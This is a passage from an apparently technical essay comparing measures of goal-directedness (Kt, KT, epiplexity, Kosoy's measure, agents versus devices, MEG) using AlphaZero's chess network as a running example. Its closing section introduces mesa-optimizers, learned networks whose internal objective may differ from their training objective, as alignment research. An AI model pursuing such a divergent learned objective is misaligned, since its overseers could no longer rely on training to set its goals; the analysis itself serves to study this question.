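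The negative logarithm of $2^{-2\ell}/t$ is $2\ell + \log t$, so the prior penalizes time as much as Kt does and length twice as much, although Schmidhuber presents it as based on the fastest description of an object instead of the shortest. Filan and colleagues also propose a variant with weights of $2^{-\ell}/t$, which corresponds exactly to Kt.

A logarithmic time penalty also depends less on the choice of computer. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) notes that simulating a program on a universal machine may multiply its running time $t$ by a factor on the order of $\log t$. For a computation of $10^{23}$ steps, that factor is around 76, which adds about 6 bits to Kt but makes the time term in KT 76 times as large.

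### Three descriptions of AlphaZero's network

AlphaZero's policy network, playing without search, shows how much the choice of measure matters. Ruoss and colleagues report that AlphaZero's networks have 27.6 million parameters. The other figures below are assumptions, and only their rough size matters.

- Description A is the list of weights. At 16 bits per parameter, it takes about $4.4 \times 10^8$ bits. A network of this type applies most of its weights once on each of the 64 squares, with a multiplication and an addition each time, so a move takes about $4 \times 10^9$ operations.
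- Description B consists of the rules of chess, the goal of giving checkmate, and a deep search. It takes $10^5$ bits, or about 12 kilobytes, and $10^{15}$ operations per move.
- Description C consists of the rules, the goal, AlphaZero's training recipe and the random seed. It takes $10^6$ bits. Running it once, for $10^{23}$ operations, recreates the weights, and after that each move costs the same as in A.

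The length given for B is a high estimate, since *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) puts the rules of chess at a few hundred bytes. C works because a training run with a fixed random seed gives the same weights every time, as long as the hardware does its arithmetic in the same order.

The table shows what each description costs for a single move.

| Description | Length in bits | Operations | Cost by Kt | Cost by KT |
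|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: weights | $4.4 \times 10^8$ | $4 \times 10^9$ | $4.4 \times 10^8 + 32$ | $4.4 \times 10^9$ |
| B: goal and search | $10^5$ | $10^{15}$ | $10^5 + 50$ | $10^{15}$ |
| C: goal and training | $10^6$ | $10^{23}$ | $10^6 + 76$ | $10^{23}$ |

Both descriptions that contain the goal have a far lower Kt than the weights. Time adds under 100 bits in every row, so it makes almost no difference. A much slower search wouldn't change this, since even a search through all possible games of chess (about $10^{120}$, by a well-known estimate) would add only about 400 bits. The speed prior doubles the length term in every row and leaves the order the same.

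KT reverses the order. The weights score 4.4 billion, and the search scores over 200,000 times as much. The lowest-scoring of the three descriptions is now a list of numbers with no mention of checkmate, as the critic predicted.

This result depends on counting each operation as one bit, which is hard to justify. B, the search, is about $4.4 \times 10^8$ bits shorter than A, the weights, but needs about $10^{15}$ more operations. A therefore has the lower total if one bit is equivalent to fewer than about 2.3 million operations, and B has the lower total if it is equivalent to more. If time is instead counted in runs of the network, on a chip that performs each run as a single step, the search takes as long as 250,000 steps and its total is 350,000, while the total for the weights is still $4.4 \times 10^8$. The description with the lowest total then includes the goal again, although the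 network hasn't changed.

Changing the unit helps B only for a limited number of moves, however. To generate a long record of play, B needs a new search for every move, whereas A's weights are counted only once. Even with time counted in runs of the network, A has the lower total after about 1,800 moves, or 45 games. Distillation is useful in practice for the same reason, because the weights are reused over many decisions. Under Kt the number of moves hardly matters, since even a billion moves add only 30 bits.

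The charge for C's training can also be spread over many moves. Training takes as many operations as 100 million of B's searches, so for records longer than 100 million moves, C's total is lower than B's even with a linear charge. At either charge per operation used so far, C's total stays above A's, because recreating the weights takes $10^{23}$ operations and copying them adds only $4.4 \times 10^8$ bits. C's total is lower than A's only if each operation of training adds less than about $4.4 \times 10^{-15}$ bits. The charge could be that low for all computing or for training alone. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a measure with a separate charge for precomputation.

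### A fixed time limit

A limit on running time makes the switch between descriptions sharper. If a description may use at most $10^{10}$ operations per move, only the weights fit within the limit. If it may use $10^{16}$, the search also fits, and it is a much shorter description.

Finzi and colleagues built a measure of this kind for data in general. Among all the programs that run within a time limit $T$, they pick the one that minimizes

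$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{P(X)}\right],$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the program and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data $X$ using the program's predictions. They call the length of the best program the epiplexity of the data. It measures how much structure someone with that much computing time can find in the data, as opposed to what still looks random.

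AlphaZero is one of the puzzles that motivate Finzi and colleagues. A deterministic process can't add more Kolmogorov complexity than its own short program contains, so AlphaZero's weights can't be much more complex than its training recipe. Yet the weights take up megabytes and seem to contain a lot of knowledge about chess. They answer that the computation created the information, in the sense that matters to someone who doesn't have the computing time to repeat it. With unlimited time, the best strategy contains little information, because a short program can search the whole game.

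One of their experiments shows a switch from long, fast descriptions to short, slow ones. Networks were given a row of cells, each either 0 or 1, and had to predict the row 64 steps later. At each step, a cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbors. Some networks predicted the final row directly, and others predicted a series of 16 rows leading up to it. With a small computing budget, the direct networks gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks gave the shorter total description, and both that length and the epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because these networks had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly.

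Nothing in this experiment has a goal, but the trade-off resembles the one between A and B. The direct networks had to learn many shortcuts about how patterns move and collide, which someone with enough time wouldn't need. The experiment also shows that when computing time is limited, the best available description can be long even if a very simple rule produced the data. So even if a network's weights are the only description of its play that fits within a time limit, a short description may still exist.

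### What the network's departures cost

The comparison so far has left out B's errors. A deep search predicts nearly ideal play, but the network sometimes plays worse moves. To reproduce the network's actual play, B must include a list of corrections, like the list of misprinted dots in Dennett's picture.

Suppose that the network plays the search's move in 65 percent of positions and that there are 30 legal moves. It takes 0.93 bits on average to record whether the network departs from the search. When it does, which happens 35 percent of the time, naming one of the other 29 moves takes 4.86 bits. The average cost per position is

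$$0.93 + 0.35 \times 4.86 = 2.63 \text{ bits}.$$

The 65 percent figure is an assumption. The closest measured figures come from Ruoss and colleagues, whose 9-million-parameter networks chose Stockfish's best move in 57 to 63 percent of test positions, depending on what they were trained to predict. Those networks were smaller than AlphaZero's and learned from a different teacher.

Without any description of the network, recording one of 30 moves takes 4.91 bits. B therefore saves about 2.3 bits per position, which offsets its own length of $10^5$ bits after about 44,000 positions, or 1,100 games. For shorter records, a plain list of the network's moves takes fewer bits, so including a goal shortens the description only when the record of behavior is long enough.

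But the record can also be too long for B. The weights need no corrections because they reproduce every move exactly, so A becomes shorter once B has needed $4.4 \times 10^8$ bits of corrections. This happens after about 170 million positions, or roughly 4 million games. The figure isn't very sensitive to the assumed rate of agreement. At 57 percent, A becomes shorter after about 144 million positions, and at 90 percent, after about 460 million. This calculation doesn't include computing time, so even someone who puts no penalty on it would eventually prefer the weights to "it searches for checkmate".

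C overtakes B much sooner, because it also reproduces the network exactly and is only 900,000 bits longer than B, which is about the length of the corrections for 340,000 positions. The weights never have the lowest Kt of the four descriptions. The plain list of moves has the lowest for a short record, the goal with a search for a medium one, and the training recipe for a long one.

Both estimates treat the network's departures as random, which they probably aren't. If the network tends to miss long forced sequences, for example, a depth-limited search might predict some of its mistakes. Adding such details would make B longer but shorten the corrections. The description would still contain a goal and a planner, but the planner would play worse chess.

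The file size of a network's weights can also greatly overstate how much the network has learned, especially if it is large and has little training data, according to Finzi and colleagues. One of their methods encodes a training run instead of the weights. The sender and receiver train identical copies of a student network, and the sender transmits just enough information to select each training example from a teacher network's predictions. The closer the student's predictions are to the teacher's, the fewer bits each example takes.

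The receiver has to repeat the student's training to recover its weights, so this method, like C, shortens the description but takes more time. Unlike C, it doesn't require specifying what counts as winning. If it reproduced a chess network of the same quality in a tenth of the space, that network's description would overtake B after about 17 million positions. The description would still be about 44 times C's assumed length.

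The goal is a necessary part of C, because the program wouldn't produce this network without the line that scores checkmate as a win. But the goal appears in C as a training objective, and whether a training objective is also the policy's goal is a separate question.

### Goals that fit any policy

Some descriptions that include a goal are uninformative. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether a machine could infer people's preferences from their behavior without assuming that people are rational. In their setup, a planner $P$ turns a reward function $R$ into a policy $\pi$, written $P(R) = \pi$. They looked for the simplest planner-reward pair that fits a known policy.

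They found three degenerate pairs that fit any policy and are among the simplest:

- The planner ignores the reward and always follows $\pi$. The reward is zero everywhere.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward is 1 for whatever $\pi$ would do and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever $\pi$ would do.

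Each pair contains the whole policy plus a few lines of code. Any other pair that fits must also contain enough information to generate the policy, so it can't be much shorter. For AlphaZero's network, the first pair is the weights with an empty goal. In the second, the goal is to play whatever the network plays.

A penalty for computing time seems to count against the second pair. To find the move with the highest reward, the planner checks every legal move, and each check runs the policy again. With 30 legal moves, one decision takes 30 runs of the network, or $1.2 \times 10^{11}$ operations. This adds only 5 bits to the pair's Kt, but its KT is about 27 times that of the plain weights.

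In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show that neither measure removes the degenerate pairs. They define the cost of a pair as the lengths of the two programs plus a charge for running them together:

$$Kt(P,R) = \min_{\alpha_P,\,\alpha_R}\left\{\, l(\alpha_P) + l(\alpha_R) + \log t\bigl(\alpha_P(\alpha_R)\bigr) \right\},$$

where $\alpha_P$ and $\alpha_R$ are programs for the planner and the reward, $l$ is length and $t$ is running time. KT is the same without the logarithm. The first pair costs almost nothing extra by either measure, since its planner never looks at the reward and takes as long as the policy itself.

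For the other two pairs, the planner can read the source code of the reward function. The reward program is the policy inside a thin wrapper that runs it and checks whether its choice matches a given action. The planner first looks for that wrapper. If it finds one, it extracts the policy, runs it once and returns its choice. Otherwise it compares all the actions as usual. The planner's outputs are the same as before for every reward, but on this one it is nearly as fast as the policy alone.

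This weakens the critic's argument. The weights score lower on KT than a search for checkmate does, but a goal-plus-planner description with an empty goal scores nearly the same as the weights. The claim that no goal appears in the lowest-scoring description must therefore mean that no informative goal appears, and neither Kt nor KT provides a test for that.

Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. A chess program that scores a win as +1 and picks the move with the highest score plays exactly like one that scores a win as −1 and picks the lowest. The two programs are about equally long, and reversing the two signs adds almost no computing time. Armstrong and Mindermann considered other restrictions, such as limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward, but these don't help because at least one of the two is already trivial in each degenerate pair. They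 conclude that people who agree about each other's preferences must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity.

For chess networks, a natural assumption of this kind is that the planner is competent and chooses actions for their outcomes. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) takes this approach, comparing two explanations of a system's behavior. A "device" is a direct rule from inputs to outputs, while an "agent" is a goal combined with a standard planner that usually picks one of the best actions for that goal. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent. Fixing the planner rules out the first degenerate pair, and a goal that has to encode the whole policy is penalized for its complexity.

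One of their examples is the policy network of AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor. They call it "entirely reactive" but still think there is a strong case for describing it in terms of goals. Listing its weights takes a long string of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. This comparison counts the length of the goal statement but not the computing time needed to plan from it.

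Ignoring planning time can cause the opposite of the critic's error. Orseau and colleagues note that if devices are subject to the speed prior while agents' planning time isn't penalized, "everything may look like an agent". They suggest doubling the penalty on the length of the goal. This offsets the speed prior's doubled penalty on the length of a device, leaving only a logarithmic penalty on time. If the time penalty were linear, doubling the penalty on goal length wouldn't be nearly enough.

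*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) is more skeptical, and questions whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents in principle. It treats the intentional stance as optional, with many ways to interpret the same system as an agent. The degenerate pairs support the claim that there are many interpretations, but they don't show that all of them are equally useful. "It plays to win" is more useful than "it plays whatever it plays" because only the first predicts moves that the observer hasn't seen yet.

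### Whether leaving out the goal is a mistake

Only some penalties on computing time remove the goal from the best-scoring description. Logarithmic penalties, such as those in Kt and the speed prior, leave it in because no realistic search is slow enough for them to rule out. A linear penalty removes the goal if the rate per operation is high enough. At lower rates, the weights still score better than the search if the record of moves is long enough. But below about $4.4 \times 10^{-15}$ bits per operation, the training recipe, which names the goal, scores better than the weights no matter how long the record is. A fixed time limit removes the goal if it is too short for the search.

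With a linear charge or a short time limit, the result is correct about computing time in practice. Someone who wants to know the network's next move should run the network. The network isn't carrying out the deep search in description B, because $4 \times 10^9$ operations aren't enough for it. They may be enough for a small amount of look-ahead, but the operation count alone can't establish whether the network does any.

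KT doesn't show that the search has a goal and the network lacks one, because KT measures the moves, and its minimum is over all programs that produce them, whichever program is actually running. With the same 65 percent agreement, AlphaZero's weights plus 2.63 bits of corrections per position also reproduce a record of the search's own moves, in a tiny fraction of the search's running time. The description of the search's moves with the lowest KT therefore doesn't mention checkmate either. If that shows that the network has no goal, it also shows that the search has none, even though a programmer wrote the goal into the search's code.

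The critic could avoid this by measuring the program that actually runs instead of the program with the same output that scores best under the time penalty. But the argument would then rest on how the two systems work inside, not on the time penalty. A system that fails the search test for goal-directedness can still pass the prediction test.

KT also measures only what it takes to reproduce exact moves, but goals are useful for rougher predictions. Someone who knows that the network plays to win can predict that it will beat a beginner, without running a search or looking at the weights. To predict this from the weights alone, they would have to simulate whole games against a model of the beginner.

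Finally, a linear charge leaves out the computation needed to produce the weights, because it treats them as already available. Before anyone had trained AlphaZero, nobody could have chosen description A without first running something like $10^{23}$ operations to produce the weights, using a program that specifies what counts as a win.

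## Measures that depend only on behavior or performance

Vanessa Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence includes the resources needed to produce a network's weights. Kt and KT measure the fewest resources needed to reproduce a policy's moves. Kosoy's measure instead uses the fewest resources needed to do as well as the policy, by any moves, and compares this with the resources needed to state the goal. A policy scores highly if its goal is easy to state but hard to achieve.

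### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

Kosoy points out that every policy is optimal for some utility function and some prior, meaning a probability distribution over the environments the policy might be in, so such optimality can't define goal-directedness. The utility function can be contrived to fit the policy, or the prior can make any other behavior lead to disaster. Kosoy therefore penalizes the complexity of the utility function and the prior, measured in the same units as the complexity of the policy.

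That currency is a cost $C$. Imagine a program that runs once and prints a circuit, which then chooses every action. For a neural network, running the program corresponds to training, and the circuit is the trained network. The cost has five parts:

- Description length $\ell$: the length of the program in bits.
- Computation time $t$: the size of the circuit.
- Computation space $s$: the depth of the circuit or the number of bits it remembers between actions, whichever is larger.
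- Precomputation time $t_{\text{pre}}$: how long the program runs.
- Precomputation space $s_{\text{pre}}$: how much memory the program needs.

Kosoy takes the logarithm of the two times, as in Kt, and adds everything up, with a price on each resource:

$$C = \ell + a_1 \log t + a_2\, s + a_3 \log t_{\text{pre}} + a_4\, s_{\text{pre}} .$$

Any of the weights $a_1$ to $a_4$ can be zero. A policy's score is the lowest total for any program that produces it.

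Let $V(\pi)$ be the expected utility of policy $\pi$, given a utility function $U$ and a prior $\zeta$. Kosoy's measure is then

$$g(\pi) = \max_{U,\,\zeta} \left[\, \min_{\pi' :\, V(\pi') \ge V(\pi)} C(\pi') \;-\; C(U) \;-\; D(\zeta_0 \Vert \zeta) \right].$$

The minimum is the number of bits needed to describe the simplest policy $\pi'$ that does at least as well as $\pi$. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far the prior is from a default prior $\zeta_0$ that favors simple environments. Suppose that the rules of chess and the goal of winning take 5,000 bits to describe, and that the simplest policy as good as AlphaZero's network takes 60,000. Leaving out the term for the prior, the network scores 55,000 bits for this goal.

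Kosoy looks for the goal with the largest gap between the complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well as $\pi$ and the complexity of the goal itself. A contrived utility function does badly by this standard. If $U$ rewards whatever $\pi$ does, it has to contain a copy of $\pi$, so it is about as complex as $\pi$. The simplest policy that does as well as $\pi$ can't be more complex than $\pi$ itself, so the gap is at most about zero. Any goal much simpler than the policies that achieve it therefore scores higher. Armstrong and Mindermann looked for the simplest explanation of a policy instead, and couldn't rule out contrived utility functions.

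With the goal and prior fixed, the score depends on the policy being tested only through $V(\pi)$, the level that rivals have to reach. A network and a tree search that get the same average results against the same opponents therefore get the same score, even if one takes milliseconds per move and the other takes minutes. If the search gets better results, as AlphaZero's does, its score is at least as high as the network's. Two players that are equally good at winning can still get different scores when the measure takes the maximum over all goals, since one of them may be better at something else.

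The score also has a ceiling, because a policy counts as its own rival. This means $g$ is at most $C(\pi)$ minus the bits for the goal and prior, where $C(\pi)$ is the smallest total, in bits, for any program that produces the policy, including its computing time. In the earlier example of three descriptions of AlphaZero's network, that program is the training recipe. With a weight of 1 on both times and 0 on space, the recipe takes $10^6$ bits plus about 110 for computing time. The network's score for winning at chess is therefore at most about a million bits, although its weights take up 440 million. The deep search in that example plays at least as well and takes about 100,000 bits, which lowers the ceiling to 95,000.

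Weighting training time more heavily would hardly change this. Each doubling of the training time would have to add about 10 million bits before the recipe's total matched that of the weights. Memory matters more, because Kosoy doesn't take its logarithm. Training must keep the weights in memory, so if each bit of memory adds one bit to the total, the recipe comes to at least 440 million bits. The deep search doesn't need that memory and still keeps the ceiling low.

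Kosoy also notes that increasing the penalties on computation can lower $g$ by at most a constant. Larger penalties also count against the rivals, which tends to raise $g$. A linear time penalty, as in KT, can remove the goal from the best description of a policy, but in Kosoy's measure it can make the same policy look more goal-directed.

### The unbounded version

Kosoy at first thought that the measure needed to penalize computation. Without a penalty, "do whatever is best for $U$ given $\zeta$" seems to be a complete program for an optimal policy, and it is only a constant number of bits longer than $U$ and $\zeta$. Achieving the goal would then never take many more bits than describing it, so every policy would score close to zero.

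Kosoy later corrected this. The unbounded version replaces $C$ with Kolmogorov complexity $K$ and uses the Solomonoff prior as its default, a mixture of all computable environments in which shorter programs get more weight. The mixture itself isn't computable, so no computer can run the short program above, and an optimal policy may have no program at all. AIXI, an idealized agent devised by Marcus Hutter, is one such policy and has an infinite score. A computable policy's score is at most about its own Kolmogorov complexity. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

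The correction makes little difference for chess. The rules are known and computable, so a program can plan with them, and ignoring running time lowers the 95,000-bit upper bound by only about 50 bits.

The original definition handles contrived beliefs less well than contrived goals. For example, a prior could give 99.9 percent of its weight to a world where any departure from $\pi$ leads to permanent disaster, and 0.1 percent to $\zeta_0$. This prior assigns every possibility at least a thousandth of the probability that $\zeta_0$ does, so the divergence is at most $\log 1000$, or about 10 bits, no matter how complicated that world is. The definition therefore seems to let almost any complex policy score highly. The version in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* avoids this by penalizing the length of a joint description of the utility function and the universal computer that defines the prior.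 A computer with the disastrous world built in has to contain $\pi$, so the penalty cancels the gain in score.

Kosoy argues that this version can recover a policy's goal from its behavior, contrary to Armstrong and Mindermann. The candidate goals are the utility functions that come close to the maximum, and they should roughly agree if the policy is highly goal-directed. Kosoy conjectured that if a policy is AIXI for two utility functions, the two must be equivalent in a certain local sense. The conjecture is false as stated, but a modified version may be true.

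### Agents and devices

Kosoy's measure requires a search over all possible goals and rivals, which nobody can carry out. Orseau and colleagues compare only their two hypotheses, agent and device, and consider them equally likely before seeing any behavior. Let $M_g$ be the probability that the agent hypothesis assigns to the system's recorded outputs, given its inputs, and let $M_d$ be the same for the device hypothesis. Bayes' rule then gives

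$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

The test used a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four colored balloons. Under the device hypothesis, the triangle's next move depends only on what is in front of it and on its last move. There are 24 such contexts with four possible moves in each, which gives about $10^{14}$ different rules. Under the agent hypothesis, the triangle is trying to reach one of the balloons. A planner computes the best moves from every square, and the triangle takes one of them except for some fraction of errors. The device hypothesis averages over the possible rules, and the agent hypothesis averages over the possible goals and error rates.

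The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each hypothesis assigns to the path, so lower numbers are better.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
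| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

For the direct path to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1 in favor of an agent. The slow path to the blue balloon also favors an agent, because that balloon is hard to reach by following a simple rule. The rule "turn right at a wall" predicts the wall-follower's path much better than any of the four goals, even though an observer might say that it "wants to avoid walls".

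The result for the switching path depends on letting the agent change its goal occasionally, as Orseau and colleagues did. Without this, the agent hypothesis scores 92.1 (lower is better), which is worse than the device hypothesis. A similar allowance might help describe Ruoss and colleagues' chess transformer, which switches between winning plans.

The calculation uses only inputs and outputs, so a chess network and a search that choose the same moves are equally likely to be agents. Computing time matters only for the explanations of the moves. If devices include all possible programs, weighted by length alone, one of them is a planner with the goal written into it. The device hypothesis can then match any agent by adding that planner's code, so the evidence for agency can never exceed the planner's length, which is again about 95,000 bits in the chess example. Using the speed prior for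 devices weakens this limit, because it gives less weight to devices that spend time planning.

### Predicting choices from a goal

MacDermott and colleagues compare a goal with pure chance instead of a rival rule. To arrive at 0.19 for the mouse that walks toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, they need a prediction of how a mouse that wants cheese but makes mistakes will behave. For each level of success, they use the most random policy that achieves it, because this adds no further assumptions. These policies have the form

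$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_\beta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_\beta(s,a')}},$$

where $Q_\beta(s,a)$ is roughly the utility to expect after action $a$ in situation $s$. The number $\beta$ measures rationality. At zero the choices are random, and as $\beta$ grows they approach the optimum. If the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, then $\beta = \ln 2$ gives a probability of $2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8$, which matches the mouse.

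The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the largest improvement over random guessing that any $\beta$ can achieve:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{|A|}\right)\right],$$

where $|A|$ is the number of available actions. Since $\beta$ can be negative, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always walks toward it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases.

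Like Kosoy's measure, MEG depends only on performance once the goal is fixed, at least in environments where the next state depends only on the current state and action. MacDermott and colleagues show that the derivative of the maximized expression with respect to $\beta$ is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[U]$, which depends on the policy $\pi$ only through its average utility. The expression is also zero for every policy at $\beta = 0$, so two policies with the same average utility get the same score. For example, a mouse that always finds the cheese when it is on the left, but only 60 percent of the time when it is on the right, also scores 0.19. A distilled network and a planner with the same average utility therefore get the same score, even if they often choose different moves.

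A policy gets a lower score for succeeding at an easier goal. In a windy grid with a cliff along one edge, the optimal policy scored 37.8 when there was one goal square but only 21.4 when there were two, because more policies do well at the easier task. MacDermott and colleagues also used a small neural network to search for the utility function that best explained each policy. With this method, the score fell only from 34.3 to 32.1, because the policy still headed for the nearest goal square and so looked strongly directed toward that one square.

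The result depends on which utility functions are allowed. If utility can depend on the policy's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utility over other variables, such as the states of the environment. Excluding actions isn't enough in chess, because each legal move leads to a different position, so a utility function over positions can still encode most of a player's choices. A utility function that depends only on the final result of the game cannot encode them.

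A score of zero is also hard to interpret. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a grid with no cheese, where a mouse searching for cheese does no better than one wandering about, so every behavior scores zero. They also describe two mice competing for one piece of cheese, where each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. MEG assumes a single decision-maker, so applying it to chess means treating the opponent as a fixed part of the environment. The score can then change with the opponent.

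### Random goals and random actions

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, consider a whole population of goals at once. They compare two ways to generate a policy at random. One picks an action at random for every state. The other picks random rewards for the states or the moves between them, then finds a policy that is best, or nearly best, for those rewards. The score of a policy $\pi_0$ is the ratio

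$$G(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random rewards})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random actions})}.$$

In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, there are $4^{10}$, or about 1.05 million, deterministic policies, and random actions produce each equally often. If random rewards lead to a certain policy once in 100,000 draws, that policy scores about 10.5. Policies that are optimal for many different goals score high. A stricter version rewards only a few states, so a good policy has to plan further ahead.

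Since nobody can check every reward function, Xu and Rivera train a classifier on policies of both kinds. A policy's score is $G = p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the classifier's probability that the policy came from random rewards, so a probability of 0.9 gives a score of 9. In small artificial worlds, the most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies made for a goal did this less often and kept more states within reach. The classifiers there couldn't reliably distinguish policies made for a few rewards from those made for many.

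One of Xu and Rivera's tests directly compares fast policies with search. In a simulated taxi with 500 states and 6 actions, the fast policies looked up a learned value for each action and took the highest. The search policies used the same values in 1,000 rounds of MCTS. Xu and Rivera expected the search policies to look more goal-directed, but their classifiers rated the two about the same and were less confident about the search policies. Xu and Rivera call the test inconclusive, partly because the results changed with the training settings. The classifiers received only the policies' choices, so they had no direct evidence of which choices came from a search.

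### Performance relative to capability

When a measure rewards success, a weak player who tries hard can score lower than a strong one who doesn't. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a system's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities. If $R_\pi$ is the system's result on a task, $R_0$ the result of acting at random, and $R_c$ the best result possible at the system's level of capability, then

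$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]}{\mathbb{E}[R_c] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]}.$$

In one task, a language model builds the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but every measurement is noisy. Everitt and colleagues first ask the model only to estimate a block's height, and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes the same errors and always picks the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. Suppose random pairs average 15 cm, the simulated builder averages 17.5 cm, and the model averages 17 cm. The model's score is its gain over random pairs divided by the simulated builder's gain, or $2/2.5 = 0.8$.

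Eight models were tested in March and April 2025, and all have since been superseded. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In another task, models had to plan two towers of equal height and then build them while random disturbances interfered. None did this perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored close to 1 because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4o scored lower because it was nearly perfect when asked only to carry out a given plan, yet did no better than the others on the whole task.

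The method assumes that a small task shows what a model can do and that the model can combine the parts. It also measures only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to finish quickly may have another goal that conflicts with careful measuring.

A chess network's goal-directedness score depends on what counts as its capability. By the ratings in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, AlphaZero's network should score 4.7 percent without search and 73 percent with search against their largest transformer. If the network's capability is what it can do in one forward pass, and it always plays its best guess, its goal-directedness is 1. If its capability includes search, its goal-directedness without search is about 0.06 (assuming that a random player scores nothing). The lower figure would fit only a complete engine with its search switched off, because the network alone has no search to use.

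### Luck and easy environments

These measures depend only on behavior or performance, so a policy that chooses quickly can still count as having a goal. For the same reason, a giant lookup table that stored the network's move for every position would score the same as the network. Someone who uses "goal" in Dennett's sense can accept that, since attributing the goal to either system predicts its moves equally well. But anyone who uses the word to mean that the system compares possible outcomes needs evidence about how it works inside.

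A single success can be accidental, but a long run of successes is unlikely to be. A mouse that flips a coin at a single junction finds the cheese half the time, and its choice then looks just like that of a mouse that wanted cheese. The probability of making ten correct choices in a row by chance is only 1 in 1,024, and a policy that always makes them has a MEG of $\ln 1024 = 6.9$. The probability of randomly picking one particular move out of 30, forty times in a row, is about $10^{-59}$. Kosoy conjectures more generally that a simple random process is unlikely to produce a policy with a high $g$.

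This reply works only if the observer names the goal in advance or accepts a penalty for choosing it afterwards. Ten left-or-right choices can go 1,024 ways, so an observer with 1,024 candidate goals, one for each sequence, can always find one that fits perfectly. For this reason, Kosoy penalizes longer goals, and Orseau and colleagues give each goal a prior probability.

The measures disagree when a simple rule suits the environment. If the cheese is always on the left, a mouse that always turns left gets the highest possible MEG. Kosoy's measure gives it almost nothing for getting the cheese, because a rule as simple as "always turn left" is enough to get it, and Orseau and colleagues would probably classify the mouse as a device. An observer can move the cheese to settle whether the mouse is pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such changes could separate true goals from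 ones that merely fit the usual situations, an idea they take from Kenton and colleagues, who criticize measures based on compression.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* shows that changing an agent's environment can reveal tendencies that aren't visible from its success on the original task. A language model, GPT-OSS-20B, moved through a grid toward a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Without the door, the key was useless, and the model still made the best move 97 percent of the time. But it picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its mistakes were moves toward the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67 percent of runs. Assuming that the model's only goal is to reach the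 goal square predicts nearly all of its moves in the grid without the door, but not this attraction to keys.

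## Whether the distilled network still looks ahead inside

Behavior alone can't show whether a network compares possible futures or has learned good answers. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses this distinction to define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching.

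A training algorithm is an optimizer, and the network it produces could be one too. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer. Its objective may differ from the one used in training.

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues guessed that a network that played chess well by itself would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Training can tune a network's responses in advance, but it has to divide its effort among all the situations the network may face. An internal search puts all its effort into the situation at hand. Suppose there are $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, and measure optimization in bits, one for every halving of the set of candidate policies. If training supplies $P$ bits and spends $f(x)$ of them on building a search worth $x$ bits, each situation receives

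$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits. If every bit of search costs, say, 100 bits of training, the search pays off once there are more than 100 kinds of situation. Chess has far more positions than that, although many of them call for similar moves, so the assumption that each needs its own policy is too strong.

There are also reasons to doubt that a distilled network searches internally. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to favor heuristics precomputed during training over internal search, and they expect memory to make internal search more likely. A chess policy that answers in one forward pass has little time and no memory. They also conjecture that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer.

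### Whether a fixed number of layers can search

MCTS runs hundreds of simulations in sequence, and each one depends on the results of those before it. A network with 15 layers has too few sequential steps to do the same. But each layer can do many computations in parallel, and some kinds of search need only a few steps if enough of the work is done that way.

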